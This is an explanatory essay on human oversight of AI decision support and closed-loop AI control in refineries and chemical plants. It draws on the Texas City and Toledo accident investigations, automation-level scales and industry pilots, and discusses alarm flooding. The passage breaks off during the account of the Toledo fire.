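# Human-centred design and human oversight of AI decision support in process industries

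## How a process plant is controlled and what its operators do

Process plants, such as oil refineries, chemical works, gas plants and offshore production platforms, transform materials in continuous or batch flows. The material is enclosed in steel, out of sight, and is often hot, flammable and under pressure. People therefore run these plants from control rooms, where a few operators watch measurements on screens and adjust valves, pumps and furnaces from a keyboard. Automatic controllers have done most of the routine adjusting for decades. More recently, companies have added AI decision support, which uses machine learning, probabilistic models or language models to forecast, diagnose or recommend while a person decides. In some units, an AI system now adjusts the process directly.

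Two ideas dominate the discussion of how to keep people in charge of AI decision support. In human-centred design, designers start from users' tasks and limits and repeatedly test the design with users. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system. To judge either one, readers need some idea of what an operator's job is like before AI is introduced.

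### One level, from sensor to relief valve

The liquid level in a distillation tower is one of the most ordinary variables in a refinery. On 23 March 2005, at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, the level in one tower rose until liquid ran out of the top. The spill formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), reconstructs the day almost minute by minute, in enough detail to trace the level through every device that could have helped prevent the accident.

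The tower was 170 feet (52 m) tall. Feed entered near the middle, light hydrocarbons left the top as vapour, and heavy ones left the bottom as liquid. Near the bottom, a level transmitter turned the height of the liquid into an electrical signal. It covered only a 5-foot span, from about 4 to 9 feet above the base, so a reading of p percent meant a height of 4 + 0.05p feet, or 6.5 feet at 50 percent. The transmitter could not measure levels above 9 feet.

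The signal went to the distributed control system (DCS), the computer system that runs the plant's routine control loops and shows operators measurements and alarms. A control loop compares a measurement with a set point, the value the operator wants, and moves a valve to reduce the difference. In automatic mode, if the level rose above the set point, the DCS opened the valve on the heavy outlet at the bottom further. In manual mode, the operator enters the valve opening directly, and it stays there until somebody changes it, even if the level changes. The written start-up procedure specified automatic mode at 50 percent, but on the day the operator had the valve shut in manual mode.

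An alarm signals that the operator needs to act, but does not itself change the process. Engineers normally give each alarm a limit and a priority. The priority depends on how bad the consequences would be and how little time the operator has, and colour, sound or place in the list can then distinguish urgent alarms from minor ones. The tower had two alarms for high level. The DCS raised one when the transmitter read 72 percent. The other came from an independent switch at 7.9 feet, with its own wiring, so that one broken transmitter could not disable both. The first sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed active through the whole start-up, but the second never sounded. Nobody on the crew knew the height at which it should have, and the operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had come down.

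An interlock goes further than an alarm by automatically forcing or blocking an action when some condition holds. On the tower's furnace, a trip cut off the fuel if the flow of liquid through the furnace tubes fell too low, before the tubes could overheat. Losing the level in the tower meant losing this flow, tripping the furnace and interrupting the start-up, so operators ran the level high on purpose. This avoided the danger they knew but risked overfilling the tower, which no automatic device guarded against. Over 19 start-ups in five years, CSB counted 65 excursions above the high alarm limit and nine below the low one.

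For the most serious hazards, companies put such logic in a safety instrumented system, which automatically brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. It is separate from the DCS so that a fault there does not disable both the control and the protection. A safety instrumented system could have stopped the feed to this tower when the level got too high, but the tower had no automatic safety device for level.

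The remaining safeguard was the relief valves, mechanical devices that open under pressure and need no computer. The three valves were set to open at 40, 41 and 42 pounds per square inch. At about 1:14 p.m. liquid filled the pipe leading down to them, and its weight pushed them open. In six minutes they discharged about 51,900 gallons into a disposal drum that was too small and whose stack opened to the air. Engineers call each independent safeguard a protection layer, and they often count an operator's response to an alarm as one.

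### Who does what

The board operator watches and adjusts the process through screens. Field operators, whom American refineries often call outside operators, work at the equipment. At Texas City, one board operator and three field operators normally ran three process units, with a frontline supervisor and an experienced technician on each crew. The central control room was about 500 feet from the tower.

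Operators are busy even when a plant is running steadily. França, Hollnagel and Praetorius (2022), in *Analysing the interactions and complexities of the operations in the production area*, observed five crews on an oil production vessel off Brazil and interviewed the operators after their 12-hour shifts. Control room staff moved between several screens while talking by radio to colleagues outside and to maintenance teams. Field operators started and stopped pumps, took samples, turned manual valves, drained water and walked a daily inspection round, which one described as the time when he "feels" the plant. The two groups depend on each other. When a value on the screen looks wrong, control room operators ask someone outside to read the local gauge, which may itself be corroded or out of reach. In one case a scaffolder had screwed a tube into a level meter and ruined it. Five crews on this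 kind of installation don't represent the whole industry, but operators throughout it need to check screen readings against the equipment.

During start-up, the operator has to manually control loops that normally run in automatic and know which step comes next, while alarms sound because the plant is not yet in its normal state. In 1996 Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before BP, reviewed 15 years of its own data and found that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal operation. A BP assessment estimated that the board operator's routine work on the three units took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, before any start-up work. Earlier internal reviews had recommended a second board operator for start-ups, but on 23 March there was only one, who had worked 29 days in a row.

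Supervisors are supposed to make sure that the outgoing shift tells the incoming one what it has done, that the crew has the right procedure, and that someone experienced is at hand. At Texas City, the night operator who had filled the tower left early, and the log entry for his work read "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with". The only day supervisor who knew the unit arrived more than an hour late and left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody with his knowledge replaced him.

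Written procedures are the other support, and the two main accounts of the accident differ on their role. BP's own *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005) stressed that the crew had omitted or not followed several steps and that supervisors had not checked which procedure was in use. CSB accepted that the crew deviated, but also found that operators had filled the tower beyond the transmitter's range in 15 of the 19 earlier start-ups. The procedure did not deal with the level swings they kept meeting, yet managers certified it as up to date every year. CSB's explanation is better, because when successive crews break a rule in most start-ups and management does not react, an investigator can learn little from the breach about the particular crew on shift when things go wrong.

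### Why upsets are hard

An upset, or abnormal situation, is a disturbance that the routine control system cannot handle. The operator has to take over when the plant's behaviour is least familiar. The CSB documented a long upset in its report on a September 2022 fire that killed two workers at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio.

That afternoon the crude tower, which splits crude oil into fractions, was producing more naphtha (a light, flammable liquid) than the plant could take, because the unit that normally received it was down. Shortly before 5 p.m. a board operator began cutting the light crude from the tower's feed to reduce the naphtha. Another pump, which supplied heavy crude, automatically sped up to keep the total flow constant. The new mixture took about 40 minutes to reach the tower. Temperatures in the tower then climbed, the cooling flows failed one after another, and a surge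 of vapour condensed into more naphtha. The operator's change had increased the naphtha it was meant to reduce, but too much time had passed for anyone to connect the two by watching the screen.

The drum that collects the naphtha then went from 65 to 89 percent full in under two minutes. Its high alarm was set at 68 percent and its high-high alarm at 70, so at that pace the second alarm came no more than about ten seconds after the first. The board operators, already working through a flood of alarms, opened a valve to drain the drum into a neighbouring plant that was supposed to be out of use. From there the naphtha overflowed into a vessel meant for fuel gas.

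The naphtha had nowhere to go because of a change made the previous evening, almost a day earlier. An operator had partly closed a valve that drains water from the same drum. Water rose, spilled into the naphtha line, disturbed the neighbouring plant and raised the pressure in a row of heat exchangers. A relief valve there shook so violently that a drain pipe eventually broke off, and the refinery had to shut down the receiving unit. Field operators, who could see the danger, had asked by radio to bypass the shaking section. The coordinator in the control room, who had the authority to approve the bypass but could not see the danger, did not agree until seven minutes later. By then the leak was too severe for anyone to reach the bypass valve.

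Instruments add a difficulty of their own. A new gauge on the Toledo drum read 69 percent when the water reached the point of overflow, where the old gauge had read 100, and the refinery had not told the operators. At Texas City the gap was far wider. CSB calculated the true level afterwards and set it against what the operators had on the screen:

| Time, 23 March 2005 | Reading on screen | Height implied by the reading | Calculated true height |
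|---|---|---|---|
| After the night filling | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The board operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so a slow fall looked right to him. He did not ask anyone to check the glass gauge on the tower's side because it had been too dirty to read for years.

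Other numbers did contradict the level reading. At 10:10 a.m. the DCS showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving, and even the 4,100 was an error, since the outlet valve was shut. The difference, 15,900 barrels a day, is about 460 gallons a minute. One foot of a tower 12.5 feet across holds roughly 920 gallons, so by the displayed figures the tower was filling at about 30 feet an hour while its level reading fell. Any engineer can do this calculation, called a material balance, on paper. But the inflow and outflow appeared on different screens, the DCS did not calculate the balance, and the procedure did not require it or explain how to do it.

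### Three kinds of model

AI in the control room is meant to do such calculations, and much harder ones. Three types of model recur in the research.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. It can be used to infer likely causes from observations by Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a cause given the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the cause were present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a level reading falls while the outlet is shut. A bad transmitter is present in 2 percent of start-ups and would produce this pattern 50 percent of the time. A leak is present in 0.1 percent and would produce it 90 percent of the time. Multiplying each pair gives 0.01 and 0.0009, so a bad transmitter is about eleven times as likely as a leak. An engineer can inspect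 every number in this calculation. In *Decision Making for Process Control Management in Control Rooms*, Amazu, Abbas and colleagues (2023) call such models white boxes and favour combining them with neural networks, which learn patterns from data as large sets of numerical weights that nobody can interpret as reasons.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, which for process plants usually happens in a simulator. The program takes an action, such as moving a set point, and receives a numerical reward for the result. Over many trials it adjusts its choices to raise the expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state of the plant. The policy depends on the reward and the simulator, so a hazard missing from both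 has no influence on it.

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It can answer an operator's question in ordinary sentences, find the relevant page of a procedure or summarise a shift log. A fluent answer is not evidence of a correct one, and the model has no information about the plant's current state unless engineers connect it to live data or someone types the data in.

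A wrong instrument reading can mislead any of these models, just as it can mislead an operator. Software that accepts a level reading of 78 percent without checking it will work from 7.9 feet of liquid, as the crew at Texas City did. The software also adds a step between the operator and the process, because the operator now has to judge its advice as well as the instruments.

For more than three hours that morning, the board operator had full formal authority over the outlet valve and could have opened it with a few keystrokes. But he lacked an accurate picture of the tower, a display that exposed the contradiction, a colleague with time to look and a reason to doubt what he saw. AI decision support gives the operator a finished analysis, and often a proposed action, which he may have only seconds to accept or reject. What must be true for a person to be in control of a decision that a machine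 has prepared?

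## Degrees of automation: from forecasts to AI that runs the unit

How much the operator has left to do depends on what engineers call the degree of automation, which is how much of the noticing, interpreting, deciding and acting the machine does. The operator still has a great deal to do if the software only estimates when an alarm will sound, but very little if it has already moved the valve.

### Four stages and ten levels

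*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The scheme's purpose is to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, since automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia of petroleum engineering, applies the same stages to oil and gas, defining acquisition as sensing and registering data, analysis as drawing inferences from it, decision as selecting among alternatives, and action as carrying out the choice.

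A machine can take over each stage partly or wholly. Automation of deciding and acting is usually rated on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. The scale runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it acts regardless of human input.

A hypothetical fault shows how the stages and levels differ in practice. A tank holds methanol, a flammable liquid. Nitrogen fills the space above it at 20 millibars above atmospheric pressure, which keeps air out. When a pump draws methanol from the tank, a valve opens to let in nitrogen to replace it. The nitrogen valve sticks while the pump keeps running, and the pressure falls by 1 millibar a minute. After 10 minutes it is 10 millibars above atmospheric, and the low-pressure alarm sounds. After 22 minutes it is 2 millibars below atmospheric, and a relief valve lets in air to keep the tank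 from collapsing. The air can then form a flammable mixture with the methanol vapour.

If the software only acquires information, it measures the pressure and draws the trend. The operator has to notice the fall, work out the cause, choose a response and carry it out. If the software also analyses, it might calculate after two minutes, at 18 millibars, that the alarm is eight minutes away, and estimate that a stuck valve is a likelier cause than a faulty transmitter. The operator still decides whether to believe this and what to do about it. He can open a bypass around the stuck valve, slow the pump, or stop the pump and starve the unit that the methanol feeds. The ten levels describe how much of this choice and its execution the software takes on:

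| Level | What the software does | What the operator still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help with the response | Finds a response and carries it out |
| 2 | Lists all three responses | Chooses one and carries it out |
| 3 | Narrows the list to two | Chooses between them and carries one out |
| 4 | Recommends opening the bypass | Judges the recommendation, then opens the bypass or does something else |
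| 5 | Opens the bypass if the operator approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Opens the bypass after one minute unless the operator objects | Objects in time or lets it happen |
| 7 | Opens the bypass, then informs the operator | Checks afterwards and reverses the action if it was wrong |
| 8 | Opens the bypass and reports it only on request | Has to suspect something and ask |
| 9 | Opens the bypass and reports it only if its own rules call for a report | Depends on those rules to find out |
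| 10 | Opens the bypass and ignores the operator | Nothing |

Suppose the transmitter has drifted and the true pressure never fell. A field operator needs five minutes to walk to the tank and read the local gauge. At level 4 or 5, the board operator can wait for that reading before anything happens. At level 6, the bypass opens four minutes before the reading arrives. At level 7, nitrogen is already flowing into a tank that doesn't need it when the operator first hears of the apparent pressure drop.

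Sheridan, who invented this scale, expressed surprise in 2000 at how seriously others had taken its level descriptions. One reason for caution is that ordinary control loops are already near the top of the scale. The controller that normally regulates the nitrogen moves its valve all day without operator approval, and the operator cannot veto a safety trip. Few people would call either a loss of human control, because engineers fixed in advance what each device responds to and what it does. The levels describe who decides, but not how wide the range of decisions is.

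The stages also don't add up to a single score. A forecasting assistant does much of the analysis but takes no action, while a simple control loop does all of the acting with almost no analysis, so neither is more automated than the other. One system is clearly more automated than another only if it does at least as much at every stage and more at one or more of them. According to *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, even experts have difficulty telling the levels and types apart, and a high level of automation at the action stage can create a new task, supervising the machine. The scheme is safer as a description of the software than of the person using it. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agree with a colleague's criticism that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The crews that França and colleagues watched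 off Brazil kept switching between screens, radio and local gauges, which doesn't look much like working through four stages in order.

### Systems that forecast and advise

Most of the AI that companies have announced for control rooms leaves the final action to a person. The best-documented pilot is at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in the delayed coking unit, which uses heat to crack heavy residual oil into lighter products and solid coke. Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reports a talk in which Frederic Robert, a senior engineer at the company, described how power fluctuations kept disturbing the unit's steam supply. Dips in pressure tripped a compressor, and the unit then had to shut down and burn off gas in the flare. The operators could have kept the compressor running by switching off less important equipment, but they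 did not have time to do so.

Honeywell, an American supplier of control systems, installed its Experion Operations Assistant to provide that time. The software forecasts events from plant data and, according to Honeywell's product description, shows them on a timeline with scheduled work. In preliminary results, Honeywell (2025) reported that the software had forecast five events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm, which was within Robert's target of 10 to 15 minutes. The operators used the warnings to shed load.

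An average over only five events can hide late warnings. Lead times of 3, 5, 12, 18 and 22 minutes also average 12, yet two of those warnings would have come too late for the target. Neither account gives the individual lead times, the number of dips that came without a warning or the number of false alarms. Without the number of false alarms, nobody can tell how often the operators would shed load unnecessarily. The pilot also covered the daily cycle of the coke drums and the use of steam to remove coke from the furnace coils, but the engineers had only one event to test the forecast on for the coils.

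Honeywell began selling the assistant in March, as "decision support", after pilots at TotalEnergies and Chevron (Honeywell, 2026). Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gives an average warning of 5 to 10 minutes in the pilots, shorter than the 12 minutes at Port Arthur alone. Robert said the steam forecasts could benefit from 15 to 25 minutes. The product also uses language models to analyse the site's data and advise operators.

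Forecasts belong to the analysis stage, but suppliers are moving on to the decision stage. Oil & Gas Technology describes Honeywell's alarm guidance for Chevron, which searches historical data for the operator actions that brought the process back to normal after an alarm, then proposes specific responses. Control Global's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge* attributes the project to the loss of knowledge when experienced operators retire. The idea is sensible, but an action can succeed many times and still be dangerous. At Texas City, operators had overfilled the tower in most earlier start-ups without a disaster on the scale of the one in 2005. Software that searched those records for successful start-ups could well have recommended overfilling the tower.

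Another supplier, ControlRooms, launched four AI agents in September 2026, each a program that carries out one part of a larger task. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* describes them in the company's own terms. The first agent looks for departures from normal patterns across thousands of instruments, the second proposes remedies, the third records operators' spoken or typed observations, and the fourth drafts the summary for the next shift. The company claims more than 30 plants as users and says that the detection agent reduces false positives, but it gives no error rates. The shift summary is in one respect the hardest of the four functions to check, although it looks the most harmless. An operator can compare a proposed remedy with the readings on the screen, but when a summary leaves out an observation, the incoming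 crew has nothing to compare.

Advice can also be about efficiency rather than faults. Evonik, a German chemicals group, uses a system called COMPAS to help separate 1-butene from similar molecules at its Oxeno plants in Marl and Antwerp. Engineers ran more than a million simulated operating scenarios, then trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. The models recommend an operating point on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision. Evonik reports that the first applications used about 6 percent less steam per unit of product. It does not report how often operators follow the recommendations, so readers can't tell how much the result depends on the quality of the advice and how much on operators' use of it.

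### Systems that adjust the process themselves

In closed-loop AI control, an AI system adjusts the process without a person approving each action. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese supplier of control systems, claims the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for this purpose, on a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Its heat comes partly from the waste heat of other processes and partly from steam. The control task is to adjust two valves so that the liquid level stays steady and the column uses as much waste heat as possible, despite disturbances from the weather. Conventional control had failed at this, so operators had been adjusting both valves by hand.

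The project went from advice to control in steps. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Yokogawa vice president says the program learned in a simulator over about 30 trials. Engineers then compared its output with historical and live data, and the plant's technical team checked its connections to the safety and alarm systems. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* adds that during this evaluation, operators typed the AI's proposed valve settings into the DCS themselves. After the evaluation, the AI controlled the column directly for 35 days, from 17 January 2022 until a scheduled maintenance shutdown. It resumed after the shutdown and became part of routine operation.

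Yokogawa reports that the column used 40 percent less steam under AI control than under manual control, and made no off-specification product. Conventional control could not manage this column, so the saving doesn't indicate what a plant would gain on a unit that already runs well under automatic control. Yokogawa also doesn't say whether any instrument failed or, if one did, how the AI performed.

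At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several reinforcement-learning agents control the removal of acid gases. An amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam then drives these gases out so that the plant can reuse the solution. Yokogawa (2025) introduced the agents in three phases, section by section. It reports 10 to 15 percent lower amine and steam use, about 5 percent lower power use and far fewer manual interventions, with a detailed evaluation still under way. It does not give the baseline period or the number of interventions before and after. Fewer interventions could mean that the process needed less correction or that operators had become less inclined to correct it.

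Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition in June and planned to sell it from the third quarter. It includes the Operations Assistant and adds agents that make "recommendations and automated decisions" and act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. The petrochemical company Borouge International hosted a live trial at its complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Process Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* reports that the trial indicated potential efficiency gains of up to 20 percent, 20 percent less downtime and up to 15 percent lower operating costs, but does not present these as results achieved.

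Cognition departs further from earlier practice than Yokogawa's controllers do. The AI at Yokkaichi controls two valves and one column, whereas Honeywell offers agents for abnormal situations in general, which companies have kept operators in the control room to handle. Honeywell also expects each operator to take on a wider scope, and less experienced operators to run plants as a veteran would. If a company staffs its control room on that expectation, fewer or less experienced people will be available when the agents fail.

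### Approval, safety systems and the off switch

The companies' public accounts differ a good deal in how much they disclose about control:

| System | Approval of each action | What stays with the safety systems | Who can switch the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experion Operations Assistant | Operators take the actions themselves | Not stated | Not stated |
| ControlRooms agents | Staff act on the proposed remedies | Not stated | Not stated |
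| COMPAS | The operator makes the final decision | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI control at Yokkaichi | None | The existing safety instrumentation | Plant staff, who then return to the DCS |
| AI control at Fadhili | None | The existing safety and interlock functions | Not stated |
| Experion Cognition | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The gaps matter a great deal for Experion Cognition, because the difference between level 5 and level 7 is whether an agent asks for approval before it acts. They matter less for the advisory systems, since an operator can ignore a dashboard.

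Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that Fadhili's safety and interlock functions "remained fully intact" when Yokogawa connected the agents to the DCS. This is an important safeguard because a separate safety system can shut the unit down whatever the AI does. But it covers only the hazards for which someone designed a trip, and the Texas City tower had no trip for high liquid level.

An optimiser can also run a plant closer to a limit while every trip stays in place. Evonik says that operators often run such plants with a margin to protect product quality, which uses more energy, and that its models find the best balance between quality and energy use. In the methanol tank, an optimiser might save nitrogen by holding the pressure at 15 millibars instead of 20. The same stuck valve would then set off the alarm after 5 minutes instead of 10. Staff would see the savings in the monthly figures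 but would notice the lost five minutes only during an upset.

The staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that they had no worries, partly because they could stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. On this column, though, normal operation meant moving two valves by hand, which the operators now practise less because the AI does it. During the 35-day run, several operators telephoned a colleague to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were able to stop it but were not sure they were allowed to. Sheridan's scale does not include this difference, which depends on what managers have told the crew.

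### Where the models are weak

Serious upsets are rare, so plant data contain few examples from which a model can learn to predict them. Suppose that a unit records its measurements every minute and has one two-hour upset in three years. The upset fills 120 of about 1.58 million records, or 0.008 percent. A model that always predicted normal operation would be right for more than 99.99 percent of the records but useless for predicting upsets. Evonik acknowledges that historical data cover only a fraction of the possible plant states and that nobody has ever observed some of them.

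Simulation is the usual way to supply examples of faults that a plant has never had, and both Evonik and Yokogawa rely on it. It can produce thousands of examples of a fault, provided that somebody thought to include that fault. In defining autonomous control AI, Yokogawa is careful to claim only that such a system handles unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". An operator would need to know what that extent is, and it can't be inferred from savings in steam and power.

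Instruments fail too, and the effect on an automatic controller depends on the direction of the error. At Texas City the level reading was badly wrong, but it never fell below the 50 percent set point in the hours before the explosion. An ordinary control loop in automatic mode would therefore have opened the outlet valve and drained the tower, despite the bad transmitter and without any AI. Had the transmitter stuck at 45 percent, the same loop would have closed the outlet and filled the tower faster. Unlike this loop, a model with many inputs can compare the level with the flows in and out and flag a contradiction, but only if its designers have built or trained it to detect faulty inputs. None of the published results from Port Arthur, Yokkaichi or Fadhili covers a failed sensor.

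A model that was accurate when it went into service can become less accurate as heat exchangers foul, catalysts age and maintenance crews replace equipment. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with other US agencies and partners in six other countries. The guidance covers AI in the computer systems that run physical equipment, and it lists the drift of process models over time as a significant risk, along with the bypassing of safety processes. Accuracy can also drop abruptly. With the new gauge on the Toledo drum, a model trained on the old one would have treated a reading of 69 percent as safe when water was already overflowing.

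In 2023 Yokogawa said one benefit at Yokkaichi was that the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the maintenance shutdown. Its later account, however, describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after that shutdown. Both can be true if the old model still worked and the engineers replaced it anyway, but then the year of operation is weaker evidence that one unchanged model can cope with a changed plant.

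Robert's list of improvements at Port Arthur suggests a related weakness. He wanted the forecasts to account for severe weather, ongoing maintenance and equipment failures in connected units, like the one that caused naphtha to back up at Toledo. These weaknesses tend to coincide. A start-up after maintenance combines altered equipment, recently serviced instruments and a plant state with little data behind it, so an average from months of steady running is a poor guide to the hours when operators most need help.

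### When advice becomes control

On paper, the boundary between AI decision support and closed-loop AI control lies between levels 5 and 6, because up to level 5 nothing happens unless a person agrees. But if an operator agrees every time, the valve moves exactly as it would under closed-loop control, only a few seconds later. It is then questionable whether the AI is still just giving advice.

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how well an operator catches the system's errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. One operator accepts all of them. Another rejects 8 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 7 of the right ones. Their acceptance rates are close, at 100 and 98.5 percent, but the first operator lets 10 wrong actions through and the second lets through 2. An operator's approval protects against errors only if the operator is less likely to accept a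 recommendation when it is wrong. If none of the 1,000 had been wrong, an attentive operator and an inattentive one might have produced identical records. A company can tell them apart only by studying cases in which the advice was wrong, whether real or staged in a simulator.

To reject bad advice, an operator needs evidence that does not come from the AI itself, such as a local gauge or a material balance, and enough time to consult it and still carry out an alternative. He also needs to know that refusing will not get him into trouble. Twelve minutes' warning of a steam dip may allow a check, while a recommendation in the middle of an upset may not. The same software can therefore advise the operator in one situation and in effect control the unit in another. Site rules can also turn a forecast into a decision without any change to the software, for example if managers instruct operators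 to shed load at every forecast.

The hand-typed settings at Yokkaichi are a borderline case. If the operators entered every value the AI proposed, the column was already running on the AI's policy, and the operators were passing its settings from one computer to another. But someone saw each setting before it took effect, and the engineers used this step to evaluate and refine the model. Yokogawa has not said how many settings the operators refused to enter.

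Always accepting the system's advice may be reasonable when the system is better than the operator at a well-understood task, such as balancing two valves. Asking the operator to approve every move would then waste attention. But in that case the company should treat the system as closed-loop control and protect it with limits, alarms and trips that do not depend on the operator's approval. The worst arrangement is between advice and closed-loop control, where the AI in effect decides but the safety case still counts the operator as an independent check.

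## Alarm flooding: definition, measurement and the Toledo refinery fire

Operators can check a machine's advice only if they have attention to spare, and during an upset alarms may take up all of it. An alarm flood is a period in which one operator receives more alarms than he or she can answer, commonly defined as more than 10 in 10 minutes. The ASM Consortium, a group of companies and universities that studies abnormal situations in process plants, considers this rate about the most a person can analyse and react to. It warns that above this rate operators perform much worse and the risk in the plant rises sharply.

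### Floods and faulty alarms

The word "flood" describes a period, and engineers have other terms for individual faulty alarms. If the pressure in the methanol tank dips below its low-pressure alarm limit of 10 millibars for a few seconds whenever a large pump starts, then recovers without help, the alarm is a nuisance alarm, because the operator has nothing to do about it. If the pressure hovers around 10 millibars, so that the alarm sounds and clears several times a minute, it is a chattering alarm. Engineers can prevent much of this with a dead band, which keeps the alarm active until the pressure is well clear of the limit, say at 12 millibars, or with a short delay before the alarm sounds or clears. If maintenance staff empty the tank and the alarm stays on for days, it is a standing alarm. It takes up a line on the screen, operators get used to seeing it, and it can't signal anything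 new while it is on.

If 20 such tanks share a nitrogen main and the main fails, 20 low-pressure alarms sound within a few minutes. Each alarm is correct, sounds once and needs attention, but together they are a flood. A company can therefore repair every faulty alarm and still flood its operators in an upset. A single chattering alarm that sounds 11 times in 10 minutes also passes the threshold, so the count doesn't distinguish the two cases.

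### The published limits

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) compares the refinery's alarm records with industry guidance. The most widely used guidance, the International Society of Automation's alarm management standard ISA-18.2, recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1 percent of the time in flood. To check this, engineers divide at least 30 days of records into 10-minute periods and calculate the share of periods with more than 10 alarms.

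EEMUA 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, grades the alarm rate after a major upset. It describes 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes as "hard to cope with" and more than 100 as excessive, a rate at which the operator will very likely stop using the alarm system. The ASM Consortium says a company should assess the impact of its alarms whenever the peak passes 50 in 10 minutes.

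The threshold of ten alarms in 10 minutes is a rule of thumb for finding bad periods, and a rate below it doesn't prove that the operator was coping. An operator can manage one alarm a minute if each needs only a keystroke. But Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, observe that people can need 10 minutes to notice, understand and act correctly in a crisis. One such alarm would occupy an operator for the whole period.

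The classic precedent is the explosion at Texaco's refinery near Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, which injured 26 people. A thunderstorm had upset the plant that morning. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or 250 per 10 minutes. At Toledo, 28 years later, there were 281 alarms in the busiest 10 minutes of the evening.

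### From a water valve to a fire

The fire at BP's refinery near Toledo on 20 September 2022 is a case about alarms, and CSB's account of it involves no AI system. The upsets began the evening before with a partly closed water valve on the drum that collects the crude tower's naphtha, and they first opened a relief valve at about 3:20 a.m. The night crew closed the relief valve, but the pressure rose again after 7 a.m. A drain pipe then broke off and released about 64,000 pounds of naphtha, which did not ignite, probably because field operators quickly sprayed it with water.

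The refinery then shut down the unit that treats naphtha and bypassed the neighbouring gas plant, where a tower uses naphtha to wash sulphur compounds out of gas. Operators opened a bypass pipe from the tower's gas inlet to the fuel gas drum, a vessel that mixes gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers. But they also left the inlet to the tower open, so if liquid in the tower rose to the height of that inlet, it would run through the bypass into the drum.

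The crude tower kept running, but its naphtha could now go only to storage, through a control valve too small to handle an upset. Pressure at the top of the tower opened relief valves at least 11 times during the day shift. The high-pressure alarm there stayed on from about 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. This standing alarm indicated a real and serious problem throughout.

Between 3 and 4 p.m., managers and engineers met to discuss the tower. They considered shutting down the crude unit or putting it on circulation, which stops the feed and keeps the oil already inside moving at a lower temperature. They decided against both. One of them summarised the meeting in an e-mail but never sent it, and CSB found no evidence that anyone told the night shift about the options. The coordinator who took over the control room that evening said he had "never seen it operate like that".

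Two board operators worked the console that night instead of the usual one. The regular operator had been working alone in the control room for less than a month, and a colleague with six years' experience had come in to help. The night shift changed the crude feed, which sent a surge of naphtha into the collecting drum, and the operators looked for somewhere to put it. At 5:41 p.m., with the drum 89 percent full, they opened the valve to the gas plant. One of them later said they thought they could store the naphtha there and so keep a compressor from tripping. They did not know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the gas plant's tower, which made the tower fill faster.

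The tower's high-level alarms sounded at 5:53. At 6:06 a board operator shelved them, temporarily removing them from the active list. Three minutes later naphtha began to pour from the tower into the fuel gas drum.

The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 and its high-high alarm at 6:15. At 6:17, seven minutes after the first alarm, a board operator radioed the field crew to check the drum, though the timeline in the same CSB report puts the call at 6:16. From 6:10 through 6:17 the console received 55 alarms, about one every nine seconds. One board operator said of that time, "Alarms are still just pouring in". The drum's alarm had high priority and was marked by colour, but this helps little when an operator is already behind with everything else.

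Field operators reached the drum almost at once and opened its drains to the flare system and the sewer. The control room told them to "just drain it as fast as you guys can". They believed the liquid was the nonflammable, water-based amine solution that sometimes collected there. By 6:20 black smoke was coming from the crude furnace, because naphtha had overflowed the drum and reached the burners.

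Two of the field crew, the brothers Max and Ben Morrissey, remained at the drum to finish emptying it. They were an operator and a trainee who had stayed on from the day shift to help.

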